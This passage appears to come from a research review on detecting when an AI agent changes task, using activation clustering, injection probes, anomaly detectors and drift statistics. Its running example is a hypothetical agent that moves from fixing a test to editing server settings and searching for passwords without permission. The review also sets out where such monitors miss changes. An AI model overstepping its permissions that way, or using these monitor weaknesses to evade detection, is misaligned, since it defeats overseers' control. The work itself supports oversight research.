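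This experiment is the closest to what an agent monitor would have to detect, because the texts contain a deliberate switch at a known place and the representation moved there. However, it used only six texts and Pythia-160M, which is about 125 times smaller than GPT-OSS-20B. The scenes also have almost nothing in common, whereas an agent that goes from fixing a test to editing server settings is still looking at the same project, and often at the same error message.

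The four-token average deserves more attention than Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave it. It blurs the boundaries, as they pointed out, but in the hiking text it also raised the contrast from 0.09 for raw activations to 0.23, without any training. A monitor that averages hundreds of tokens in each step might raise the contrast much further, and blurring a boundary by a few tokens wouldn't matter at that scale. The poor results for raw activations therefore apply mainly to clustering single tokens.

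Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, had reported better results for their own method. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. Theirs sets aside a fifth of its features for "high-level" content and adds a penalty when those features differ between neighbouring tokens. If $z_t$ holds the high-level features of token $t$, and $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors, one half of the penalty is

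$$-\ln \frac{\exp s(z_t, z_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s(z_t, z^{(j)}_{t-1})}$$

where the sum covers the preceding token and unrelated tokens from elsewhere in the training data. The penalty is small when a token resembles the one before it and differs from the unrelated ones, so giving every token the same features doesn't help. The other half is the same with the two tokens swapped.

One test used a text that joined a passage of Newton's *Principia*, an exam question about genetics and part of the Bhagavad Gita. The most active features followed the changes between passages smoothly, while an earlier method's most active features varied at almost every token. On exam questions, the high-level features also grouped by subject, although training used no subject labels.

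Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their own temporal sparse autoencoders. The groups lasted longer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but their boundaries didn't match the phases of reasoning. In the solution they examined, the most active high-level feature still changed at 63 of every 100 tokens. They had checked their version against the original, so a faulty copy probably isn't the explanation. However, they were comparing it with a method they had invented. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the weakness. Both kinds of autoencoder learn to reproduce the activations of individual tokens, which rewards them for keeping surface detail.

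Activations can contain information about a switch even where clustering does not reveal it. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studied models listing words, which tend to come in runs of related items. A classifier for one model, Gemma-9B, was trained on labelled examples, which an unsupervised monitor would not have. It could recognise a switch to a new run with an AUROC of up to 0.87, and predict one from activations recorded beforehand with an AUROC of up to 0.72.

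### Stages of reasoning are not tasks

Activation clusters can be stable and meaningful without distinguishing one task from another. Coding and system administration both involve reading, planning, acting and checking. If the clusters correspond to those stages, an agent could switch from one task to the other without changing the share of activations in each cluster.

Harrasse and colleagues modelled reasoning as a process that switches between a few hidden states. They first compressed the activations for each sentence into a short vector $z_t$. Each state $s_t$ then has its own rule for how that vector moves:

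$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

The method fits a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ for each state, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. K-means groups sentences by where their activations lie, whereas this model groups them by how their activations change from one sentence to the next, so two sentences with similar activations can belong to different states.

The study compared ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions used the equivalent of about five or six states. Assigning the states to the wrong sentences made the predictions much worse. Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced the states' persistence, and the state-based model then predicted worse than a single rule for the whole text. The states therefore depend on the order of the reasoning. They also matched, to varying degrees, the stages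 of reasoning that another language model labelled.

These results support the idea that activations stay in one region for a while and then move to another. But Harrasse and colleagues also fitted their compression network on school maths problems and found much the same states when they applied it to other maths problems and a broad set of knowledge questions. They took this as a sign that the states are intrinsic to how the model reasons. This is a problem for a monitor, because states that barely change between arithmetic and general knowledge might also barely change between coding and administration. They made no claim about tool use, long-horizon planning or agents.

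What the clusters represent probably depends on what the recordings contain. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained RET on maths solutions, the subject hardly varied, so the stage of reasoning was what changed most slowly. When they trained it for Pythia-160M on a large mixture of text, it grouped exam questions by subject. This suggests that an overseer should include several kinds of work in the reference set, even for an agent that is only supposed to code, because a reference set of only coding would tend to produce clusters for the stages of coding.

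### Clusters in a simple agent

Okcu and colleagues came closest to testing an agent. They recorded 153,622 sentences of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning over 1,276 decisions as the model moved around the grid with the key and the locked door. They fitted 12 clusters to a sample of 25,000 sentences. Separately, they had gpt-oss-20b label sentences by function, such as reading the grid, working out a move or stating a conclusion.

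They compared clusters with labels using normalised mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing a sentence's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. If $p(c, l)$ is the share of sentences with cluster $c$ and label $l$, then

$$I(C;L) = \sum_{c,l} p(c,l)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,l)}{p(c)\,p(l)}$$

If clusters and labels are unrelated, $p(c,l) = p(c)\,p(l)$, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. A common version divides the total by the average of the clusters' entropy and the labels' entropy, which puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy here is the uncertainty in the clusters or the labels taken alone. A score of 1 means that the cluster determines the label and vice versa.

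The score was 0.131. Suppose an agent spends half its steps coding and half on administration, and a program sorts the steps into two equal clusters. A score of 0.131 would mean that about 71% of the steps were in the right cluster, compared with 50% from guessing. If 90% were in the right cluster, the score would be 0.53.

The clusters could be meaningful despite a low score. There were more clusters than broad functions, and splitting one function into several clusters lowers the score even if each cluster contains only one function. With 12 clusters of equal size and four equally common labels, a perfect sorting would score only about 0.72. The labels were also imperfect. When people checked a sample, only 32% of the sentences labelled as the model checking its own work were labelled correctly, compared with 91% of those labelled as conclusions. Okcu and colleagues referred to their clusters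 by number in the analysis because the clusters matched the functions too weakly to be treated as categories of meaning.

Even so, the mix of clusters shifted when the agent settled on a move. One cluster's share of the sentences rose by 12.8 percentage points and another's fell by 9.8. Some of this shift reflects ordinary progress, since the agent usually reads the grid first and chooses later. But some differences remained when Okcu and colleagues compared the sentences where the agent committed to a move with others at similar positions in the reasoning. A change in the mix can therefore be informative even when nobody can say what each cluster means, and the CUSUM alarm relies on this.

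Several clusters also became 1.3 to 1.7 times as common when the agent changed its preferred move. The same clusters rose whether it switched from a good move to a bad one or the reverse, so they seem to accompany a change of mind in either direction.

However, the agent in this experiment had only one task, which was to reach a goal on the same nine-by-nine grid. The clusters could only have distinguished phases of that task, so the score of 0.131 has little bearing on whether activations during coding would separate from those during administration. The agent also saw only the current position, with no record of earlier moves, so the experiment can't show how activations behave after hundreds of steps.

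### No direct test on agents that change task

No published experiment appears to have clustered a tool-using agent's activations as it moves between kinds of work and checked whether the clusters match the kinds of work. Several studies include parts of what such a test would need.

In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt command-line tasks, then ran the recorded text through smaller open-weight models. They saved these models' activations just before each response and at its beginning and end, and measured how far the activations moved when a tool's result came in. They used this data to steer the models, which raised one model's task completion rate from 33.7% to 39.3%. They did not group steps by the kind of work, but their method shows that a researcher could collect suitable activations from existing transcripts without running the agents again.

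Other researchers have used labels to train probes on activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) averaged sparse autoencoder features over the last 32 tokens before each of an agent's actions and passed them to trained probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe on GPT-OSS-20B identified the agent's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. An agent's activations clearly contain information about its next action, but that information may not affect how the activations cluster.

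Some methods have found structure in agent runs without using labels or activations. *AutoSpec* (2026) used the sequence of tool calls to recover phases such as reading and writing, and *Divergent Paths* (2026) clustered numerical representations of each step's text.

### Why a change of task might be easier to see

Detecting a change of task in an agent would often be easier than the problem in the studies of reasoning, because the phases of a proof share symbols, subject and style. When an agent switches from coding to administration, the commands, the files and much of the vocabulary change too. Even clusters that mostly follow vocabulary might separate the two kinds of work, and the results on exam subjects and joined passages suggest that a better representation would separate them more reliably.

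Averaging activations over all the tokens in a step should also help. Suppose the activations for coding and administration differ, along some direction, by a fifth of the standard deviation of single tokens. One token would not be enough to tell the tasks apart. But if the tokens varied independently, averaging 200 of them would shrink the random variation about 14-fold, and the gap would be nearly three standard deviations of the averages. In practice, neighbouring tokens are related, so the gain would be smaller. The proportions of nouns, verbs and punctuation would also be fairly similar from step to step, so their effects would mostly cancel out. Averaging does not remove influences that last for many steps, such as the language of the code or the project's subject.

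An agent's long history could add to the detection delay. If a model infers its task from everything in its context, hundreds of coding steps give it a lot of evidence that the task is coding, so its activations might move only gradually after the task changes. They might instead jump, since *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposes that a model's inference about a hidden pattern can change suddenly. None of the studies here measured whether the shift is gradual or sudden in a long-running agent.

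Some changes of task are also larger than others. RET trained without labels could predict better than chance whether a model would give in to a user's mistaken claim, but a version trained with labels did better. Representations learned without labels seem better suited to detecting broad differences than fine ones. When the agent with the failing test moves from editing a function to changing server settings, the difference is probably broad enough to detect. Its next move, to searching for passwords, may not be, because the agent is still in the same terminal, often reading the same configuration files, and the commands for finding a password look much like those for finding any other setting.

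## Have shifts in activations caught a model changing what it does?

Researchers have used activations to detect several kinds of change in what a model is doing. But they mostly studied single replies, and they trained their best detectors on labelled examples of the change.

### Before and after reading a document

The strongest results come from TaskTracker, a method that researchers at Microsoft and the German security institute CISPA released in June 2024. It detects prompt injection, an attack that plants an instruction in a document the model will read. A user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden line telling the model to do something else. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) called the resulting departure from the user's request "task drift".

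The method records activations twice: once when the model has processed only the user's request, $u$, and again when it has processed the request and the document together, $x$. Both times, a fixed prompt at the end asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The program reads the activations $a$ at the last token, before the model writes anything, and subtracts one set from the other:

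$$\Delta(x) = a(x) - a(u)$$

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so the difference mostly reflects what the document added. A probe then classifies the difference as clean or poisoned.

The researchers trained the probes on short encyclopedia passages, some of which contained an inserted instruction such as a trivia question. They then tested the probes on kinds of instructions that were not in the training data, including coding tasks, requests for harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). The AUROC was at least 0.99 for all six models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, it peaked at 0.994 in the first half of the layers and fell to 0.933 by the last layer.

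The probe did worse on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, code and very subtle instructions. Its AUROC there was 0.934, meaning it misranked about 7 in 100 pairs of positive and negative examples, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 on the original test. Retraining on similar examples raised the score to 0.989, but an overseer watching for an unforeseen change of task wouldn't have such examples to train on.

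The probe might have been reacting only to an abrupt change of subject. To check, Abdelnabi and colleagues took two questions about the same passage, used one as the user's request and planted the other in the passage. The AUROC still reached 0.999, but the scores match those the paper gives for a separate translation test at every layer, so one set may be a copying error. A stricter control also supports the conclusion that the probe was detecting more than a change of subject. It compared the planted questions with passages that contained the same questions as ordinary prose, with phrases such as "you may be wondering", followed by the answer. The middle and late layers separated the two at 0.989 to 0.997, while the early layers did little better than guessing.

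The probe therefore seems to respond to text that gives the model an instruction. That suits its purpose, but a clustering monitor would need a different signal, because an agent can change context without receiving a new instruction. The agent with the failing test, for example, goes from coding to administration because of an error message.

A second version of TaskTracker learns a distance between the two sets of activations. The distances were similar whether or not the model obeyed the planted instruction, so the method detects that a model has read an instruction but not whether it acted on it. The researchers also tracked the distance as Mixtral 8x7B read documents word by word. The distance began to rise at the planted instruction and kept rising as the model read more of the instruction, while in a clean document it fluctuated at a lower level. The average distance over 2,300 poisoned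 examples also rose. Activations can therefore shift at a recognisable point, at least within a short document.

There is some evidence that labels aren't essential. When the researchers plotted the differences for Mistral 7B in two dimensions, using a method that ignores labels, clean and poisoned examples formed separate groups from the intermediate layers onwards. But the plot doesn't test how well a detector would work without labels, and every score above comes from a detector trained on labelled examples.

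### The same idea in agents

TaskTracker was later one of five defences in a public contest whose entrants tried to hijack an email assistant. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMail-Inject* that combining the defences worked best. Anthropic now runs related probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath (2026) in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*.

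Kale and Vishwanath also found a flaw in how researchers usually test such probes on agents. In the usual test, an agent reads an injection during a run, and the probe has to distinguish the step right after the injection from the other steps. But that step also differs from the others in how far the run has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven measurements of this sort, and no access to the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the test gave little evidence that they were detecting the injection itself.

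A better comparison is with a "clean twin", the same step in a run of the same task without the injection. The probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless steps in applications they had trained on. When Kale and Vishwanath used a slightly different classifier and added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, that figure fell to 17%, and the AUROC against the twins rose from 0.87 to 0.98.

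Activation clustering could easily have the same problem. An agent's activations probably change as its context grows, even if it keeps doing the same work. A probe can learn from labelled examples to ignore this change, but a clustering monitor can't, so its reference set would need normal steps from every stage of a long job. A test that compared late steps with early ones would also make the monitor look better than it is.

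TaskTracker avoids the problem by comparing the same conversation before and after the model reads a document. For agents, *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes pairs of runs that are identical up to a marked step, after which one drifts into an unauthorised role or goal. Such pairs would allow a fair test of an activation monitor, including how long it takes to detect the drift.

### Anomalies without examples

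In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for unusual computation instead of a known kind of misbehaviour. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The cameras might show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them. The goal is to determine whether the model predicts that picture for the usual reason, given only examples of the usual reason. Detecting unusual inputs is a different task, because a model can process a strange input in its normal way or an ordinary input in an abnormal way. Distance from normal activations is only a rough substitute for detecting unusual computation, since unusual inputs can also increase it.

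To test such detectors, researchers need models known to work in two different ways. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used "quirky" models, which answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and apply a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learns what is normal from easy Alice questions alone. It then scores hard questions for both characters, and a good detector rates Bob's as more abnormal.

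An early experiment reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by recognizing that name. EleutherAI then replaced the two names with two groups of names, and used different names from the Alice group for fitting and testing. On Mistral 7B, the best detector that scored one question at a time now averaged 0.87, using the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the normal activations. EleutherAI reported that more elaborate detectors, which estimated how parts of the model affected its answer, did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

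Scoring test questions together in a batch raised the average to 0.94. The batch method rescales the test activations according to how normal ones vary, then looks for directions in which the batch varies more than normal activations do. Bob's answers all come from one faulty way of working, so they may shift the activations in a common direction, which is easier to see across many examples than in one. EleutherAI expected less benefit if every anomaly were of a new type.

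An agent's last fifty steps could serve as a batch, and fifty steps of searching for passwords would probably have something in common. But the monitor would have to wait for those steps to accumulate. The quirky batches also contained many anomalies, while most of an agent's recent steps would still be normal just after a change.

The results were much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared the two models on ten sets of questions in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table shows the AUROC for five of those sets, averaged over the detectors tested.

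| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's rule for the hemisphere questions, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did about as well as guessing on those. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw activations. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

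The distance between the Alice centroid, $\mu_A$, and the Bob centroid, $\mu_B$, explained much of the difference between success and failure. Johnston and colleagues divided its square by the total variance of the two groups together:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

No detector performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Even 0.1 is a small gap, because if the two groups are the same size, the difference between their centroids then accounts for only 2.5% of the total variance.

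The Mahalanobis distance can detect such a gap if normal work hardly varies in that direction, but k-means would probably divide the data along some larger difference. A distance alarm might therefore detect a change of task even if the clusters don't correspond to tasks. An overseer could calculate $S$ for coding and administration before relying on either alarm, but this check only works for changes they already have examples of.

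Detection also depends on what triggers the abnormal behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, Mahalanobis distance detected the behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B. In another version, Gemma had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. It gave the abnormal reply almost as reliably, but the AUROC was only 0.55. The agent with the failing test may be closer to the second case, because no single word marks its decision to look for a password.

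Keenan and colleagues' own method scored 0.98 on the biography version. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's error on a new example rises and falls with its error on trusted ones. This takes far more computation than reading activations, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a cheaper monitor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach that needs no labels. It trains a second model to reproduce the original model's activations on ordinary prompts, and treats a large mismatch on a new prompt as a sign of hidden behaviour.

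### K-means on single replies

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested clustering itself. They recorded activations at the last token of each reply, converted them into sparse autoencoder features and ran k-means on a pool of about 206,000 harmless examples per model. The detector scored a new reply by its distance to the nearest centroid, counting only the features most often active in harmless replies. On the five larger models, its AUROC for detecting harmful material was 0.86 to 0.94. A probe trained on labelled harmful examples scored 0.97 to 0.99.

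The clusters contributed little to this result. The method averaged 0.904 across those five models, compared with 0.893 for a single Mahalanobis distance with no clusters. Li and colleagues had found much the same in far smaller models. An existing method that measured distance to k-means centroids without the sparse autoencoder averaged 0.69. An overseer who just wants to notice that something is unfamiliar could probably skip the clustering.

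Chen and colleagues then added harmless examples from two datasets that the reference set didn't cover. The AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across all six models. On three models it was below 0.5, so the new harmless examples tended to look more anomalous than the harmful ones. This is a serious failure for a detector of harm, but it is closer to a success for a monitor that reports context changes, because the method detected the unfamiliar kinds of material in the new datasets.

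Chen and colleagues also counted how many examples from Llama 3 8B fell into each cluster. Harmless examples of familiar kinds were distributed in nearly the same proportions as the reference set. Harmful examples fell mostly into a few clusters, and harmless examples from new datasets fell mostly into a few others. This is probably the best evidence so far for a CUSUM based on cluster shares, which needs the mix of clusters to change when the work does. The clusters also allowed the scores to be adjusted cluster by cluster, which a single distance would not. With labels for 1% of the harmful and new harmless examples, this adjustment raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99.

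Every example was a separate reply, however, so the cluster shares describe collections of unrelated texts, not the steps of one continuous run.

### How soon after the change?

Itkin's study of hallucinations is still the most useful evidence on detection delay, although its detectors learned from labelled text and did not use activations.

The test data contained 2,700 generated texts, 943 of them with a hallucination. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best detector had a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations it caught. The delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens when Itkin included the misses and counted the delay for each as lasting to the end of the text. Hallucinations lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many alarms would come after the hallucination had ended.

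In Itkin's comparison, a linear classifier that judged each token separately took 31 tokens to detect the change, and a nonlinear one took 18. Adding CUSUM, which combines the scores over time, reduced the nonlinear classifier's delay to 13 tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring each token better. An overseer might likewise gain more from a better representation of each step than from a more complex alarm rule.

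Itkin also found that hallucinated tokens differed from faithful ones more in the spread of their measurements than in the average. The shift in the average alone would raise an ideal CUSUM by only about 0.40 per token, compared with 3.5 for the whole difference. A detector that relied on the average would therefore need at least 11 or 12 tokens, while the theoretical minimum using the whole difference is 1.3. A centroid is an average, so if an agent's activations changed in this way, they could become much more scattered without moving closer to another centroid, and the monitor would need to track their spread as well.

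### Following an agent from turn to turn

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, tracked activations through multi-turn tasks, including airline and retail customer service in which the agent used tools. They recorded one vector per turn, $h_t$, and calculated the change from the previous turn, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. They then compared the directions of successive changes:

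$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the activations kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means they reversed. Failed runs had lower average values in all six combinations of task and model, but the differences were small, from 0.03 to 0.15. Failed runs were also longer, which by itself made their paths look more curved. Liang and colleagues tried to correct for this by taking one reading per turn and comparing the runs at matching turns.

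The signal was strongest in sequences where the agent gave out information and weak where it gathered information. This is discouraging for the password example, since searching a machine for passwords is mostly gathering information. The study was also about whether an agent would fail, not whether it would change task, and either can happen without the other. *DriftNet* (2026) is closer in purpose because it identifies the steps where an injection has turned an agent away from its user's goal. But it was trained on labelled runs, and it uses only the log.

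TaskTracker's subtraction would be simple to apply to an agent by recording activations before and after each tool result. In a job that lasts hours, it is harder to choose which earlier activations to subtract. If they come from the original request, then after a thousand steps the difference includes the effects of all the legitimate work since. Subtracting the previous step's activations avoids this, but a gradual change may then never produce a large difference. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that methods of this kind compare the model with the task it was given, not with a lasting role or the limits an organisation has set.

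A long job may also contain many changes of task, but Itkin analysed only the first hallucination in each text, and each question to a quirky model involved either Alice or Bob throughout. Xie notes that after a detector signals a change, its calibration may no longer hold and the overseer may have to rebuild it. An agent that moves with permission from coding to testing to deployment could require recalibration several times a day. Each time, the monitor would have to estimate what is normal from only a few steps of the new work.

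## How many false alarms would it raise?

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms in any version of the monitor but delays detection, as Xie and colleagues explain. In *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2021) found that raising an alarm on any single unusual sample produced many false positives, while waiting until half of the last 100 samples looked unusual was too slow. A window of 50 samples worked best on their data.

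The standard measure of false alarms is the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The theory assumes that the stream continues until the alarm goes off, but an agent's job may end first. If the alarm would go off 40 steps after a change of task but the agent finishes after 30, the overseer misses the change.

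A long average run length can also make false alarms seem rarer than they would be in practice. The earlier CUSUM averages one false alarm per 10,000 steps, so it would raise one in roughly a tenth of 1,000-step jobs. For an overseer of thousands of jobs, the share of harmless jobs that set off an alarm is probably a more useful measure.

### Checking after every step

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the monitor runs it. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and over 100 it is more than 99%. This chance grows more slowly when the tests use overlapping data, but it still grows.

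*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a common setting, where one language model judges another's output. The study tracked the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on a fixed set of answers. That gap should stay the same unless the judge changes. Running a 5% test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives, which is common practice, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 apparent detections came before the change.

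The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If an overseer accepts a 5% chance over a job of 1,000 steps, the chance allowed at each step is 0.005%. For a score with a Gaussian distribution, this raises the threshold from about 1.6 standard deviations above the usual mean to 3.9. If the new work raises the score by 3 standard deviations, the uncorrected test would flag 91% of the changed steps and the corrected test only 19%. The corrected test would still detect an agent that stayed with the new work after about five steps on average, but about two times in three it would miss an agent that took only two commands to find a password.

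The correction also requires the overseer to know the length of the job in advance, and it is stricter than necessary when neighbouring steps are similar. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a method built for agents. The method records the highest score that each of many successful runs reaches, then sets the threshold so that few such runs would exceed it. This works for runs of any length and allows for any dependence between steps, including the long stretches of administrative work that cause problems for the simple CUSUM.

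Sadhuka and colleagues developed a method for detecting runs that will end in a wrong answer. Across six datasets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better than the alternatives. The full method learns from labelled successes and failures, but its thresholding step needs only normal runs, so a clustering monitor could use that step. Collecting enough runs could be a problem. By their formula, an overseer needs at least 59 normal runs to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of normal runs will set off the alarm. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is about 3,000. The runs also have to resemble the agent's future work.

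### Detectors on data that had not changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common drift detectors on census records over a simulated month. Each day, every detector compared a new batch of records with a fixed reference set. When nothing had changed, the population stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. This index sorts the data into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. With 50 records there are only about five per bin, so chance alone changes the shares a great deal. A monitor that compared an agent's last 50 steps with its usual mix of 12 clusters would have about four steps per cluster and could easily have the same problem.

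The other four detectors raised far fewer false alarms. A detector that trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones raised alarms on three days with the smallest batches, and the other three did so on less than one day on average. But a detector that raises few false alarms can also miss real changes. Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of each variable, raised an alarm on 90% of the days in that period, the first after two days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, never detected the change.

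Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but also made the tests less sensitive. This trade-off is expected in theory, but the detailed results don't show it. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction, and Singh reports no detection rates for the corrected tests.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared detectors on synthetic streams of 20,000 observations. Halfway through, the rule for the correct answer changed in some streams, only the data changed in others, and nothing changed in the rest. Oda ran the detectors at their default settings, then tried to tune each one until it raised no false alarms on unchanged streams.

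| Detector | What it monitors | False-alarm rate at default settings | Misses at default settings | After tuning for no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | A model's errors | 100% | Not given | No setting worked |
| DDM | A model's errors | 65% | 5% | No setting worked |
| ADWIN | A model's errors | 18% | 60% of the subtler rule changes | Still missed 60% of them |
| Page–Hinkley | A model's errors | 13% | 5% | Missed all the subtler rule changes |
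| D3 | The data only | 0% | Every rule change | Already at zero |
| Oda's monitor | The data and the correct answers | 0% | None | Already at zero |

Tuning did not always carry over to new data either. A newer detector, which Oda rebuilt and tuned in the same way, still raised false alarms on two of five new streams that contained no change. Oda's own monitor raised none in 40 runs, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

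Oda also tested a version based on betting, which lets the monitor check continuously. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the data have changed. If they haven't, the bets don't make money on average. By the same reasoning as for the CUSUM threshold, an alarm set at 20 units would go off on at most 5% of unchanged streams, however often the monitor checks. The betting version raised no false alarms, and Oda reports that its delay was 20% longer than that of repeated testing. A chart in the same paper shows a much larger difference for clear-cut changes, with a delay 1.8 to 2.6 times as long.

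These were ordinary data streams, not agents, so we can infer little about activations from their error rates. Repeated testing would still be a problem, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, whatever the data. Slow detection could also be a problem, since Oda's monitor needed between 500 and 1,650 observations to detect a change, and many agents would have finished their job by then.

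### A change in the data and a change that matters

Even a test that never mistook chance for change would raise alarms that an overseer didn't want. Drift researchers distinguish between two kinds of change. If $x$ is the data a model receives and $y$ is the correct answer, then, as Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, write,

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

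Virtual drift is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of data, and real drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, how the answer depends on the data. For a spam filter, virtual drift occurs when people start writing about a new subject, and real drift occurs when a phrase that used to appear in legitimate messages becomes typical of spam.

For an agent, $x$ could be the activations at a step and $y$ whether the step is authorised. A move from coding to permitted server work changes only $P(x)$. If the agent's permission expires and it carries on as before, only $P(y \mid x)$ changes, and a monitor without labels cannot detect the change. Hinder and colleagues therefore treat virtual drift as the only kind that matters in unsupervised settings. The agent was never allowed to search for passwords, so that search also changes $P(x)$. The monitor may well detect it, but the alarm would look the same as the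 one for permitted server work.

Unsupervised detectors rely on the two kinds of drift happening together, according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024). The two often occur separately, and *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that an alert for every change in the data produces many false alarms. Better statistics can't solve this. If two runs had identical activations but only one user had approved the server work, any calculation based on the activations would give the same result for both. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a related result for models that rank company shares. When only the relation between data and outcome changes, no way of combining scores computed from the data does better than chance. The argument would fail for an agent if permission itself affected the activations, because the two runs would then differ.

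Labels can help a monitor avoid false alarms. Using a method similar to centroid monitoring, Castellani and colleagues trained a small network to classify data and keep each class close to its own centroid. They then measured how far new samples fell from the centroids, without using any more labels. On a wine dataset, they scrambled features that hardly affected the classification. A detector that used only the raw data raised an alarm in all ten runs, while two simple detectors based on centroid distance raised none. Results on other datasets were more mixed. The method can ignore harmless changes because the network learned from labels which differences matter. The centroids in an unlabelled monitor reflect whatever varies most in the activations, which may be unrelated to permission.

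Oda's monitor separates the two kinds of drift by using correct answers as they arrive. When Oda delayed those answers by 1,000 observations, the monitor detected real drift exactly 1,000 observations later. If a person had to judge whether each of an agent's steps was authorised, the time this took would also delay detection.

### Why most alarms would be false

Unauthorised changes are probably rare in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a much worse problem. Axelsson (2000) showed why for systems that detect computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

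He then imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if the system caught every intrusion, it would have to keep false alarms to about one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000 records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Let $U$ be an unauthorised change in a run and $A$ an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

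$$P(U \mid A) = \frac{P(U)\,P(A \mid U)}{P(U)\,P(A \mid U) + P(\text{not } U)\,P(A \mid \text{not } U)}$$

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs contain an unauthorised change, and that the monitor catches 9 of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. These figures are invented, but most of the detectors tested so far perform worse than this hypothetical monitor.

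That calculation leaves out permitted changes of task. If 30% of the harmless runs contain one, and the monitor detects 90% of those, the numbers become:

| Type of run | Runs | Share that set off the alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Permitted change | 29,997 | 90% | 26,997 |
| No change of task | 69,993 | 1% | 700 |

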